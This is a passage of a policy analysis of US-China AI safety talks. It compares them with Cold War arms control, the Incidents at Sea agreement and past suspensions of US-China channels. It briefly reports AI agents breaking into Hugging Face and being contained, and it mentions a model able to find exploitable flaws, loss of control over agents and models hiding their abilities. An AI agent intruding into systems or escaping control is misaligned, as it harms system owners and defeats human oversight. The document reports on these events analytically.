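Li's complaint leads naturally to the argument that a country cannot assess the dangers of a model it cannot examine, though Li does not quite make that argument. Suppose American officials warn their Chinese counterparts that a model like Mythos could break into banks. Without access to the model, Chinese experts could not measure how well it would perform against Chinese banks or check whether its safeguards work. They would have to rely on what Anthropic and the American government told them.

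American experts are in a better position because they can download and test most Chinese models. Geopolitechs reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 this way and put it about eight months behind the best American models. This imbalance helps explain why Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity a condition of cooperation. According to aisafetychina, she wants both sides to share their evaluation and red-teaming methods, and told readers in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone.

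How much access a country needs depends on what it is trying to do. Experts can compare testing methods without seeing each other's best models. Once they know about a software flaw, they can fix it without the model that found it. If Glasswing's partners fix a flaw in Linux, a Chinese company that uses Linux can install the same fix. But the partners have little reason to search software that only Chinese banks or power companies use, so China has a strong case for access to a model that can. Anthropic could run Mythos on that software itself, but few Chinese banks would hand their code to an American company.

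Anthropic also had a good reason to refuse. In May, most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired or awaiting disclosure, so anyone with the model might have been able to find and exploit them. A Chinese team using it to defend hospitals in Shanghai could also have attacked hospitals in Chicago with it, and Anthropic would have had trouble distinguishing the two uses.

Reciprocal access would be awkward for Beijing too. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to spy on Chinese AI companies. They would probably find "white-box" inspection, which gives outsiders a model's weights, code and training data, unacceptable. Open models already reveal their weights but usually not their training data. China might therefore give less access than it received if Washington ever agreed to open a model like Mythos to inspection.

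Access to a rival's model has helped in at least one emergency. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, defenders contained them with help from an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The defenders did not need Beijing's permission because the model was already public. A Chinese company facing a similar attack could not have counted on getting access to the U.S. model Mythos.

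### Chinese support for starting with shared risks

Some of the clearest support for separating AI risk from the rivalry comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Sun Chenghao distinguishes competition over chips, models and export controls from dangers that both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over agents. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he suggested that the two governments name responsible departments, decide which incidents require notice and hold regular talks between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo favoured a crisis mechanism with clear conditions for using it. Neither asked for chips in return. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun hopes that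 a focus on risk could turn "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers".

Xiao Qian, of the same center, would also begin with shared risks, but she thinks talks would go better if neither side announced new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them. Washington could meet this request by changing the timing of its announcements, without selling China any more chips. Xiao also criticizes her own government for not setting out a public agenda, which has let Americans propose most of the topics.

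Qing Yuan also recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects, but means climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Chen Qi, who directs Tsinghua's center on China-U.S. relations, likewise told People's Daily Online that the two countries could build trust in non-sensitive areas first. This is nearly the reverse of the American plan for a technical exchange. A working group that followed Qing Yuan's advice might spend its first year on flood forecasts and discuss dangerous models only after relations had improved.

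Scholars at the same institution can also differ in emphasis. Li treated Mythos mainly as a threat to China's position, but CICIR's American studies institute had cited it in May as evidence of growing global risk. According to aisafetychina, the institute's report argued that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead an effective response. CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) described the wider relationship as a "strategic stalemate" and quoted Xi's advice to do things "one by one" and build trust gradually. That sounds more like Sun's approach than Li's.

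### The American lead as leverage

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the American version of the argument for linkage during the Beijing summit in May. He told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be having "the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us", according to the news site Domino Theory. He did not say how much of the U.S. lead depended on export controls. Chris McGuire, who wants to tighten the controls, thinks Beijing sees talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

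In a policy memo that month, Anthropic made a different argument for keeping a lead. If Chinese models caught up, the company argued, developers in both countries would feel more pressure to release products quickly, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This argument could be right even if pressure on Beijing had no effect on its willingness to talk. But it depends on whoever has a comfortable lead using the extra time for safety, and American companies have often raced one another as well as China.

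Paul Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further, calling the export controls "an act of aggression". He thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, since they did not stop China from building powerful AI. This reasoning weakens his proposal, because if the controls do so little, Beijing has less reason to make large concessions to have them removed.

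According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers have a theory that mirrors Bessent's. They think the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming, so Washington wanted to talk in 2026 because China was catching up. The newsletter adds a practical reason for Washington to talk, which is that if the United States restricted models like Mythos and China did not, criminals could get equivalent ones from Chinese developers.

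### Pressure or alarm

Washington seems to have been at least as reluctant as Beijing for most of Trump's second term, although Bessent's claim implies that Beijing was the side that needed persuading. Jake Sullivan urged the incoming administration to continue the AI dialogue, but he says its officials "didn't seem particularly interested" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). On 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a Treasury official confirmed that AI would be on the summit agenda.

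Prominent Chinese figures had called for talks before anyone outside Anthropic's circle knew what Mythos could do. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed reviving the official dialogue, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither spoke for the government, which may have been less keen on talks. Still, the clearest change in spring 2026 was in Washington.

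In 2026, Beijing went from no official talks to a standing dialogue and a promised incident channel while the American lead in AI shrank. If American pressure had brought Beijing to the table, one would expect its interest to grow with that lead. According to China Daily, the benchmark gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence narrowed all year and was already down to about 9 percent in May, when Beijing agreed to talk. Export controls do not explain the timing well either, since they were in force throughout the two years without talks and Washington had loosened them slightly in January by approving limited sales of the H200 chip.

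This evidence is not conclusive. Benchmark scores may understate the American lead, because companies keep some of their strongest models back, and China is much further behind in computing power. Bessent could also reply that any substantial lead is enough, whether or not it is growing, but that would not explain why talks resumed in 2026 rather than in 2025.

There is better evidence that Beijing was alarmed by the technology itself. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers describe, including loss of control. The *Qiushi* essay is also useful evidence, because the journal is written mainly for Party members and its contributors have less reason than diplomats to tell Americans what they want to hear. Officials told the Los Angeles Times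 that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

Even so, Mythos makes the two explanations hard to separate, because it revealed both a new danger and an American advantage. A Chinese official could have worried that such models existed at all, or that the United States had one and China did not. Most likely, Beijing worried about both, and export controls had little to do with the timing. Washington had a similar pair of worries, since it feared the technology and expected China to have it soon.

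Triolo's claim is more plausible in a narrower form. Tighter controls and threats of sanctions have not stopped Beijing from agreeing to talk, but they may have made experts and companies more guarded. Xiao describes a cycle in which Washington restricted Chinese robots and power equipment on security grounds, while a Chinese government database listed a "backdoor" in Claude and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. She also says Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet. The lack of any visible technical session in November is consistent with this, but the new chip rules can hardly be the whole cause, because the governments had not announced a date before the rules came out.

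Future events could show more clearly whether pressure or alarm explains Beijing's interest in the dialogue. If a Chinese developer matched the best American models and Beijing then lost interest, Bessent's explanation would look much stronger. If a serious accident with a Chinese model made Beijing keener to talk without new American pressure, alarm would be the better explanation. Chinese negotiators' requests would also help distinguish the two. They would press for alert thresholds and emergency contacts if they mainly feared an accident, but would keep returning to chips, model access and limits on American developers if they mainly feared the American lead.

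## What arms control with Moscow shows about separation

Supporters of separate AI talks often cite the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons while opposing each other almost everywhere else. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, called compartmentalization "the bedrock of nuclear security" and complained that China had been unwilling to practise it. The history only partly supports the case for separation. Leaders in both capitals protected arms control from some crises and sacrificed it in others, and for several years U.S. policy explicitly linked it to other disputes.

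### Linkage as American policy

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Moscow was ready to start talks on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that each country could use to strike the other. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided to make the Soviets wait. They wanted Moscow's help in ending the Vietnam War and settling disputes over the Middle East and Berlin, and they could offer arms talks in return. In a letter to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*, Nixon wrote that the Soviets "cannot expect to reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension elsewhere, and that he wanted to "keep open the option that there may be no talks at all".

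Kissinger had a theoretical as well as a tactical reason for linking arms talks to political disputes. Before Nixon received the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February 1969, Kissinger sent Nixon talking points with the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. They argued that political conflicts, not the arms race as such, had caused almost all crises. They also argued that the two countries could not hold useful arms talks "while major crises fester", and that such talks might even be dangerous if they distracted governments from those crises. Dobrynin had already told the secretary of state that it would be unfortunate to link the subjects. Malcolm Toon, an American diplomat who analysed the meeting for Kissinger, thought the Soviets were interested in negotiating but "uneasy" about what linkage would mean in practice, according to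 the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

Kissinger's argument seriously challenges the case for separate AI talks, at least for some dangers. If the United States and China came close to war over Taiwan, an agreement on testing models would do little to stop either from using AI against the other. The argument is much weaker for accidents. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a period of fairly calm relations, and settling the dispute over Taiwan would not have stopped them.

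In practice, Nixon could not hold out for long. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, with the Vietnam War and the disputes in the Middle East unresolved. A harder test came in spring 1972, when North Vietnam launched a large offensive with Soviet weapons less than two months before Nixon was due in Moscow to sign the first SALT agreements. Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to cancel the summit unless the Soviet Union restrained North Vietnam. The offensive continued, and in May Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet ships used. Many of Nixon's advisers expected the Soviets to cancel the summit. Instead, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev received Nixon two weeks later, and they signed the agreements.

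The Moscow summit is the best example of arms control surviving a crisis, but neither side had isolated it from other matters. The Soviets became much more eager for a summit in July 1971, after Nixon announced he would visit China, their rival. They also hoped for trade and for recognition as an equal power. Brezhnev probably kept the meeting because he would have lost all of this by cancelling. This supports the worry that a government loses little by suspending narrow technical talks. It also suggests that the AI dialogue may gain some protection from being part of the trade consultations, as long as both sides want those to succeed.

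### Crises that stopped talks and crises that did not

| Year | Event elsewhere | What happened to arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia | President Lyndon Johnson dropped plans to open talks on strategic weapons |
| 1972 | Escalation in Vietnam | Nixon and Brezhnev met and signed the SALT agreements |
| 1980 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, begun in December 1979 | President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to shelve the SALT II treaty |
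| 1983 | Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner | Negotiators returned to Geneva, but Moscow walked out in November over American missiles in Europe |
| 2014 | Russian annexation of Crimea | New START inspections and data exchanges continued |
| 2023 | War in Ukraine | Russia suspended its participation in New START |

In 1968 the White House was about to announce that President Johnson would go to the Soviet Union to open strategic arms talks. Soviet and allied troops entered Czechoslovakia the night before the planned announcement, and Johnson called it off. His decision delayed the talks by about 15 months. The invasion did less damage to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two governments had already signed. Richard Moss, a historian at the U.S. Naval War College, writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Nixon backed ratification within months of the invasion,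 partly to show Moscow that he was serious about arms control.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did more lasting harm to SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev had signed in June 1979. The Senate never voted on the treaty, although the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* attributes the outcome to the Senate's refusal to ratify it. Carter asked for a delay because he expected to lose, and the treaty had been in trouble before the invasion. Even so, both governments largely observed its limits until 1986. A president who needs 67 senators has trouble protecting even a useful agreement from public anger at the other side. A treaty limiting frontier models would need a Senate vote, unlike an AI dialogue or incident channel.

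The 1983 walkout shows a different weakness, which is that talks can survive an unrelated crisis and still end over the weapons being negotiated. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, President Ronald Reagan denounced Moscow but sent his negotiators back to Geneva to discuss medium-range missiles. In November the United States began deploying its own in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation left. In an AI dialogue, chip controls might likewise cause more trouble than a crisis at sea, because they directly affect what each side can build.

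New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea, even though Washington imposed sanctions and NATO suspended practical cooperation with Moscow. Both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline. Inspectors gave each military information it could not easily get otherwise, so neither had much to gain by expelling them.

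### Sullivan's offer and the end of New START

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said the United States would have to end its support for Ukraine and future talks would have to include Britain and France, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He also objected that Washington wanted to inspect strategic bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. By then, unlike in 2014, the war had reached sites the treaty covered.

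Russia abandoned parts of New START but said it would respect the treaty's limits, according to PBS's *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control*. American officials later found no large violation, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. Washington retaliated by withholding the routine notices the treaty required, but Sullivan said it would still warn Russia before ballistic missile launches and major strategic exercises, as older agreements required. This is modestly encouraging for an AI incident channel, because a warning is easy to send and the sender benefits if it prevents a mistaken response.

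In the same speech, on 2 June 2023, Sullivan offered Russia talks without preconditions on managing nuclear risks and on what would replace New START after 2026. He did not want to wait for the two countries to resolve their other differences. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, first called the offer "important and positive", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. By August, Russian officials were saying that nuclear talks "cannot be isolated" from the wider military and political situation. Washington sent a written proposal in September anyway. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov answered that Russia saw no basis for discussing strategic stability amid a "hybrid war" against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. Reuters reported that he said separating nuclear talks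 from Ukraine was unacceptable because of Western support for Kyiv.

Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov gave the most considered Russian objection in 2023, when he told the news agency TASS that compartmentalization meant picking out the issues that interested the United States and setting aside those that mattered as much to Russia. *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), published by the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, likewise called the American proposal "a bad idea" when bilateral relations hardly existed. The objection resembles the Chinese complaint that Americans want to discuss the dangers of AI but not access to chips. It has some force, because the government that defines a separate subject can define it to suit itself.

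But limits on American weapons also served Russian interests, so unfair selection does not fully explain the refusal. Moscow may have thought fear of nuclear escalation would discourage Western governments from arming Ukraine. If so, reducing nuclear risk would have reduced its leverage. A government will not agree to treat a danger separately while using it to pressure the other side. There is no sign that Washington or Beijing uses the risk of AI accidents in this way, though either might come to value uncertainty about its AI-enabled weapons.

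Over the next two years the roles partly reversed. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called this "a good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China, which had suspended its own nuclear talks with Washington in 2024, refused to take part. Washington was now holding out for a broader agreement, although Ryabkov still wanted "far-reaching shifts" in American policy before any strategic dialogue.

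The two countries have had no binding limits on their strategic weapons since then, for the first time since 1972. Lavrov said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both could nearly double their deployed arsenals by fully loading every missile and bomber, but considers this highly unlikely. In late September Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

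### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

A much smaller agreement between the American and Soviet navies lasted longer than any of these treaties. In the 1960s, as the Soviet fleet grew, its ships and aircraft shadowed American ones at close range, and several collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. U.S. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's visit to Moscow.

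The rules covered how captains and pilots behaved. Ships of both navies had to:

- follow the international rules for avoiding collisions;
- avoid harassment, such as simulating attacks or shining spotlights on each other's bridges;
- communicate with standard signals and not hinder operations such as launching aircraft from a carrier;
- give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

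According to the Federation of American Scientists, each navy would send information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations would also meet every year to review the agreement. After the first review, in May 1973, the governments promised not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail.

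The negotiators left out the hardest question, which was whether to fix minimum distances between ships and aircraft. Moscow wanted them and the U.S. Navy refused. The Soviets signed after the Americans promised that the two sides could return to the subject, which was still unresolved 45 years later. The agreement also did not settle whether American warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea to keep them out of those waters, and the governments then negotiated a separate understanding on passage. Leaving a dispute out of an agreement can therefore work for many years, but the governments may later need a separate forum to address it.

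Moss finds it ironic that the naval agreement became part of a superpower summit. Nixon and Brezhnev's meeting produced nearly a dozen agreements, and the limits on missiles got most of the attention. The naval agreement began as one item in the kind of package linkage was meant to produce, but afterwards it operated separately. The AI dialogue could likewise become separate from the trade consultations in which it originated.

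Washington nearly postponed the annual IncSea review in 1980, according to Winkler (2022), *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. In April, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the U.S. Navy sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed. The next review was due in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the U.S. Navy, considered postponing it, and another admiral asked the Pentagon's civilian leaders to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

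M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the review because the Soviets might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. Cifrino also argued that the Navy should use the review because it was the place to seek redress for violations. The Pentagon did not approve a delay, and two weeks later an American delegation was in Moscow discussing the *Harlan County*.

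The Americans protested the invasion of Afghanistan by turning down lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The next few reviews were similarly plain. In 1981 the Americans took the Soviet visitors to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia, whereas earlier delegations had toured New York and Newport. Washington could thus protest without interrupting the officers' work. American and Chinese officials could likewise cancel dinners and joint photographs after a crisis and still hold a technical meeting.

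### What the naval reviews achieved

John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said after the 1983 review that the agreement had "worked very well". When the Americans noticed a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next meeting, "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman was building up the fleet to fight the Soviet Union, so he had little reason to flatter Moscow.

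The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book on the subject, reports more than 300 incidents since 1972, or about seven a year up to 2016, where the book ends. That figure combines encounters with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, and it does not show whether incidents became less common after 1972. Measuring the agreement's effect would require comparable counts from before and after, and ideally the number of times the ships met. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, which draws on American records of the negotiations, argues that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their own strategy and tactics, and that the agreement did not relieve the tension between them.

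Both sides pursued their own advantage, but this is a weak criticism because the parallel approach to AI safety depends on the same motive. The more serious limitation is that meetings could continue without improving behaviour. According to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, the Russian navy hosted a review in Moscow in June 2016, two months after Russian attack aircraft had made repeated low passes over an American destroyer in the Baltic. Further reviews followed in Newport in July 2017 and, as the U.S. Navy announced, in Moscow in July 2018. Between those two reviews, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea.

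Politics may also have prevented some of the navies' meetings. Moss mentions "breaks of several years" but gives no dates or causes. In the 2014 defence budget law, Congress barred military cooperation with Russia because of the conflict in Ukraine, and Moss thought this might obstruct a revision of the agreement. The reviews may therefore have missed some years, but they clearly survived several crises that stopped more prominent negotiations.

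### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals have sometimes gone beyond rules of behaviour and helped each other make weapons safer. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and not others, since an accidental explosion anywhere would threaten everyone. Earlier explanations stressed the political drawbacks of helping a rival and the danger of spreading weapons knowledge. Ding argues that the technology itself also affects the decision.

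Some safety measures are simple enough to explain in a conversation or a paper. In the early 1960s, American experts could convey the basic idea of permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, without revealing how the weapons worked. More complex systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together, and the engineers need enough trust to do this without giving away secrets. Ding points out that the United States helped Russia after the Cold War, when scientists from the two countries' laboratories worked together closely, but was reluctant to share complex safety technology with China and Pakistan.

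The Russian case is weaker evidence for separation than it looks, because relations were unusually good and Moscow needed money. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began an exchange in the 1990s, but it had collapsed by 1999 amid American accusations of espionage. The early Soviet case is more relevant, since Washington shared the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons around the time of the Cuban missile crisis.

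*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Ding co-wrote, cites this nuclear cooperation as a reason to think rivals can discuss AI. Ding's distinction suggests they might start with what experts can explain in writing, such as how to organize a red team or when a human should approve an agent's actions. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities may require months of joint work on actual models, which neither government is likely to allow soon.

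### When separation held, and how AI compares

Rough parity helped the two sides agree on limits. By the time of SALT, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in strategic weapons, so each side could accept a ceiling without accepting permanent inferiority. But the hotline and the sharing of safety locks came years earlier, when the United States was far ahead, and New START ended despite parity. China's best models are close to American ones on benchmarks, but it has much less computing power, so officials could disagree about whether parity exists. One new model may also shift the balance, whereas the SALT negotiators could bargain for two and a half years over missiles that took years to build. These differences are a bigger obstacle to agreeing on limits than to setting up an incident channel.

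Both sides also need to fear the same accident. A collision at sea could kill sailors on both ships, and a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy both countries. AI accidents vary more in whom they would harm. A system that escaped human control might threaten everyone, but an agent that shut down Chinese power stations could leave the United States unharmed, and some American officials might not regard that as their problem. The common interest is strongest where an accident could spread across borders or look like an attack.

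Shared interests in the underlying activity matter too. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against copying the naval model with Beijing, partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted their fleets to move freely across the oceans, while the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. It also objects that China's navy lacked global reach, which is less true now. On AI, both governments want their companies to develop powerful models, so they may find it easier to agree on preventing accidents than on which models should exist.

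Naval officers had a professional interest in the agreement and the authority to carry it out. Officers on both sides knew the same rules of seamanship, and an admiral who accepted a complaint could order his captains to behave differently. But private companies run most frontier models, so an American official who promised Beijing a safer procedure might have to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to adopt it. The government has some power over these companies, as the June order to Anthropic showed, but far less than an admiral has over his captains. Even for the navies, professional interest was not always enough. In 1980 the U.S. Navy's leaders considered postponing the review, and a lawyer and the Pentagon's civilians kept it in place.

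The lack of countable weapons is mainly a problem for limits on AI, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman's work on monitoring suggests. The naval agreement restricted conduct, so nobody had to count anything. Two crews also usually witnessed each incident and could photograph it. By contrast, when an AI agent misbehaves, the developer may hold the only complete logs. American and Chinese officials reviewing an incident could spend much of the meeting disputing what happened unless they had agreed beforehand which records to preserve and exchange.

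In every case, it mattered whether leaders protected the talks. Brezhnev kept the 1972 summit, Johnson dropped the 1968 talks, and Putin suspended New START. A low profile made the naval reviews easier to protect, since a president gained little publicity by cancelling a meeting few people had heard of. The AI dialogue has been a subject of summits and press conferences from the start. Its technical meetings might be safer from cancellation if the governments stopped announcing each one and fixed the dates a year ahead. They could also agree to take up complaints about incidents at the next scheduled meeting, which would let officials argue, as Cifrino did in 1980, that a violation is a reason to hold the meeting.

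## How U.S.-China channels have fared in past crises

U.S.-China channels have been more fragile than the reviews between the American and Soviet navies, which continued through several crises. Since 1999 one of the two governments, usually China's, has repeatedly suspended talks or left a call unanswered after a political shock. Most of the talks eventually resumed, but many took more than a year to do so, and the presidents usually had to meet first.

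### The main interruptions

Recovery times in the table run from the interruption to the next publicly known meeting or call.

| Shock | Channel and purpose | What happened | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: U.S. bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Military exchanges, arms control talks and a human rights dialogue | Beijing suspended all three | 8 months for military talks, 14 for arms control, 29 for human rights |
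| 2001: collision of a U.S. EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter | Annual talks between senior defence officials | Washington cut back military contacts | 20 months |
| 2014: U.S. charges against five Chinese officers for hacking | Working group on cyber security | Beijing suspended it | A different dialogue replaced it after 18 months |
| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Military talks on policy, on safety at sea and between regional commanders | Beijing cancelled them | 17, 20 and 25 months |
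| 2022: the same visit | Climate talks | Beijing suspended them | 3 months |
| 2023: U.S. shooting down of a Chinese balloon | Defense Telephone Link, for urgent calls between the militaries | Beijing did not take the call | 14 months until the defence ministers spoke |
| 2024: U.S. arms sales to Taiwan | Talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation | Beijing halted them | No clear return to regular talks by late 2026 |

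In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had misidentified the building, which few people in China believed. The two governments had agreed on a presidential hotline a year earlier, but calls on it went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. Negotiations on China's entry to the World Trade Organization also stopped, but resumed in September after the two presidents met in New Zealand, and the governments signed a deal in November. Beijing wanted that deal but had never much wanted the human rights dialogue, which did not meet again until October 2001.

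The hotline failed again in April 2001, when an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. This time Washington reduced contact afterwards. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had officials review proposed military exchanges one by one, and the annual defence talks did not resume until December 2002.

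The cyber working group, which first met in July 2013, lasted less than a year. In May 2014 the U.S. Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. Beijing suspended the group the same day, and it never met again. The governments set up a new dialogue on cybercrime in December 2015, following the pledge Xi and Obama made that September. The cyber working group is the closest precedent for an AI working group, because the dispute that ended it was about the subject it covered.

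Climate change was supposed to be easier to separate from the rivalry. In September 2021 John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, went to Tianjin to seek more climate cooperation. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, told him by video link that the United States wanted such cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Beijing did not act on the warning at once, and ten weeks later the two governments issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference.

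After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Climate talks resumed after Xi and Biden met in Bali that November. Military talks resumed only after the leaders met again, near San Francisco, a year later. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, the two countries' top officers spoke in December 2023, and defence policy talks followed in January.

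In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defense ministry said a few days later that it had refused because the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. Washington had already sent a signal of its own when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon.

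The nuclear talks were the newest of these channels. Officials held one round, in November 2023, before Beijing halted the talks in July 2024. China's foreign ministry blamed Washington, citing its arms sales to Taiwan. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 promises a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks with Russia, which might eventually replace the bilateral talks.

### The maritime agreement

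The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) has the longest record of these channels. The two defence ministers signed it in January 1998, a few years after a tense encounter between an American carrier group and a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea. It resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement but is weaker, because it sets no rules for captains or pilots. The two militaries added voluntary rules for such encounters in 2014.

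Officers have twice used the MMCA to discuss a specific crisis. They held a special session on Guam in September 2001, about five months after the EP-3 collision, and another in Beijing in August 2009, five months after Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. The agreement let them argue about what had happened and how to avoid a repetition, but it did not help during the emergencies themselves.

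Beijing has also interrupted the meetings more than once. It froze military contacts over arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and again in January 2010. An MMCA session in Honolulu in October 2010 was among the first contacts to resume. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not join a scheduled video meeting. American commanders accused China of not honouring its agreements, while the Chinese navy said the Americans had tried to impose an agenda. The officers met a year later.

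The MMCA was closed for 20 months after Pelosi's visit. It was the third military channel to restart since the leaders' summit, according to Defense News (2024), when officers met in Honolulu in April 2024 to review specific incidents from recent years. They met again in Qingdao in November 2024. Sim, in *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*, describes a format of two working group meetings and one plenary a year. The officers in Qingdao also set the agenda for the next year's working group.

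That group met in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025, as Trump announced his highest tariffs yet and Chinese forces were finishing exercises around Taiwan. Another session followed in Hawaii in November. The MMCA meetings continued after the change of president, which seems to have ended the AI talks. The officers already had a meeting to prepare for, while the Geneva meeting on AI had ended without a date for a second one.

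It is harder to show that the MMCA makes accidents less likely. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea, reports that critics doubt an agreement without binding commitments will achieve much. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Many took place while MMCA meetings were suspended, but the increase began before Beijing suspended them. American commanders reported an improvement soon after the November 2023 summit, several months before the meetings resumed. Orders from Chinese leaders probably changed pilots' behaviour more than the meetings did.

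### Channels that kept working

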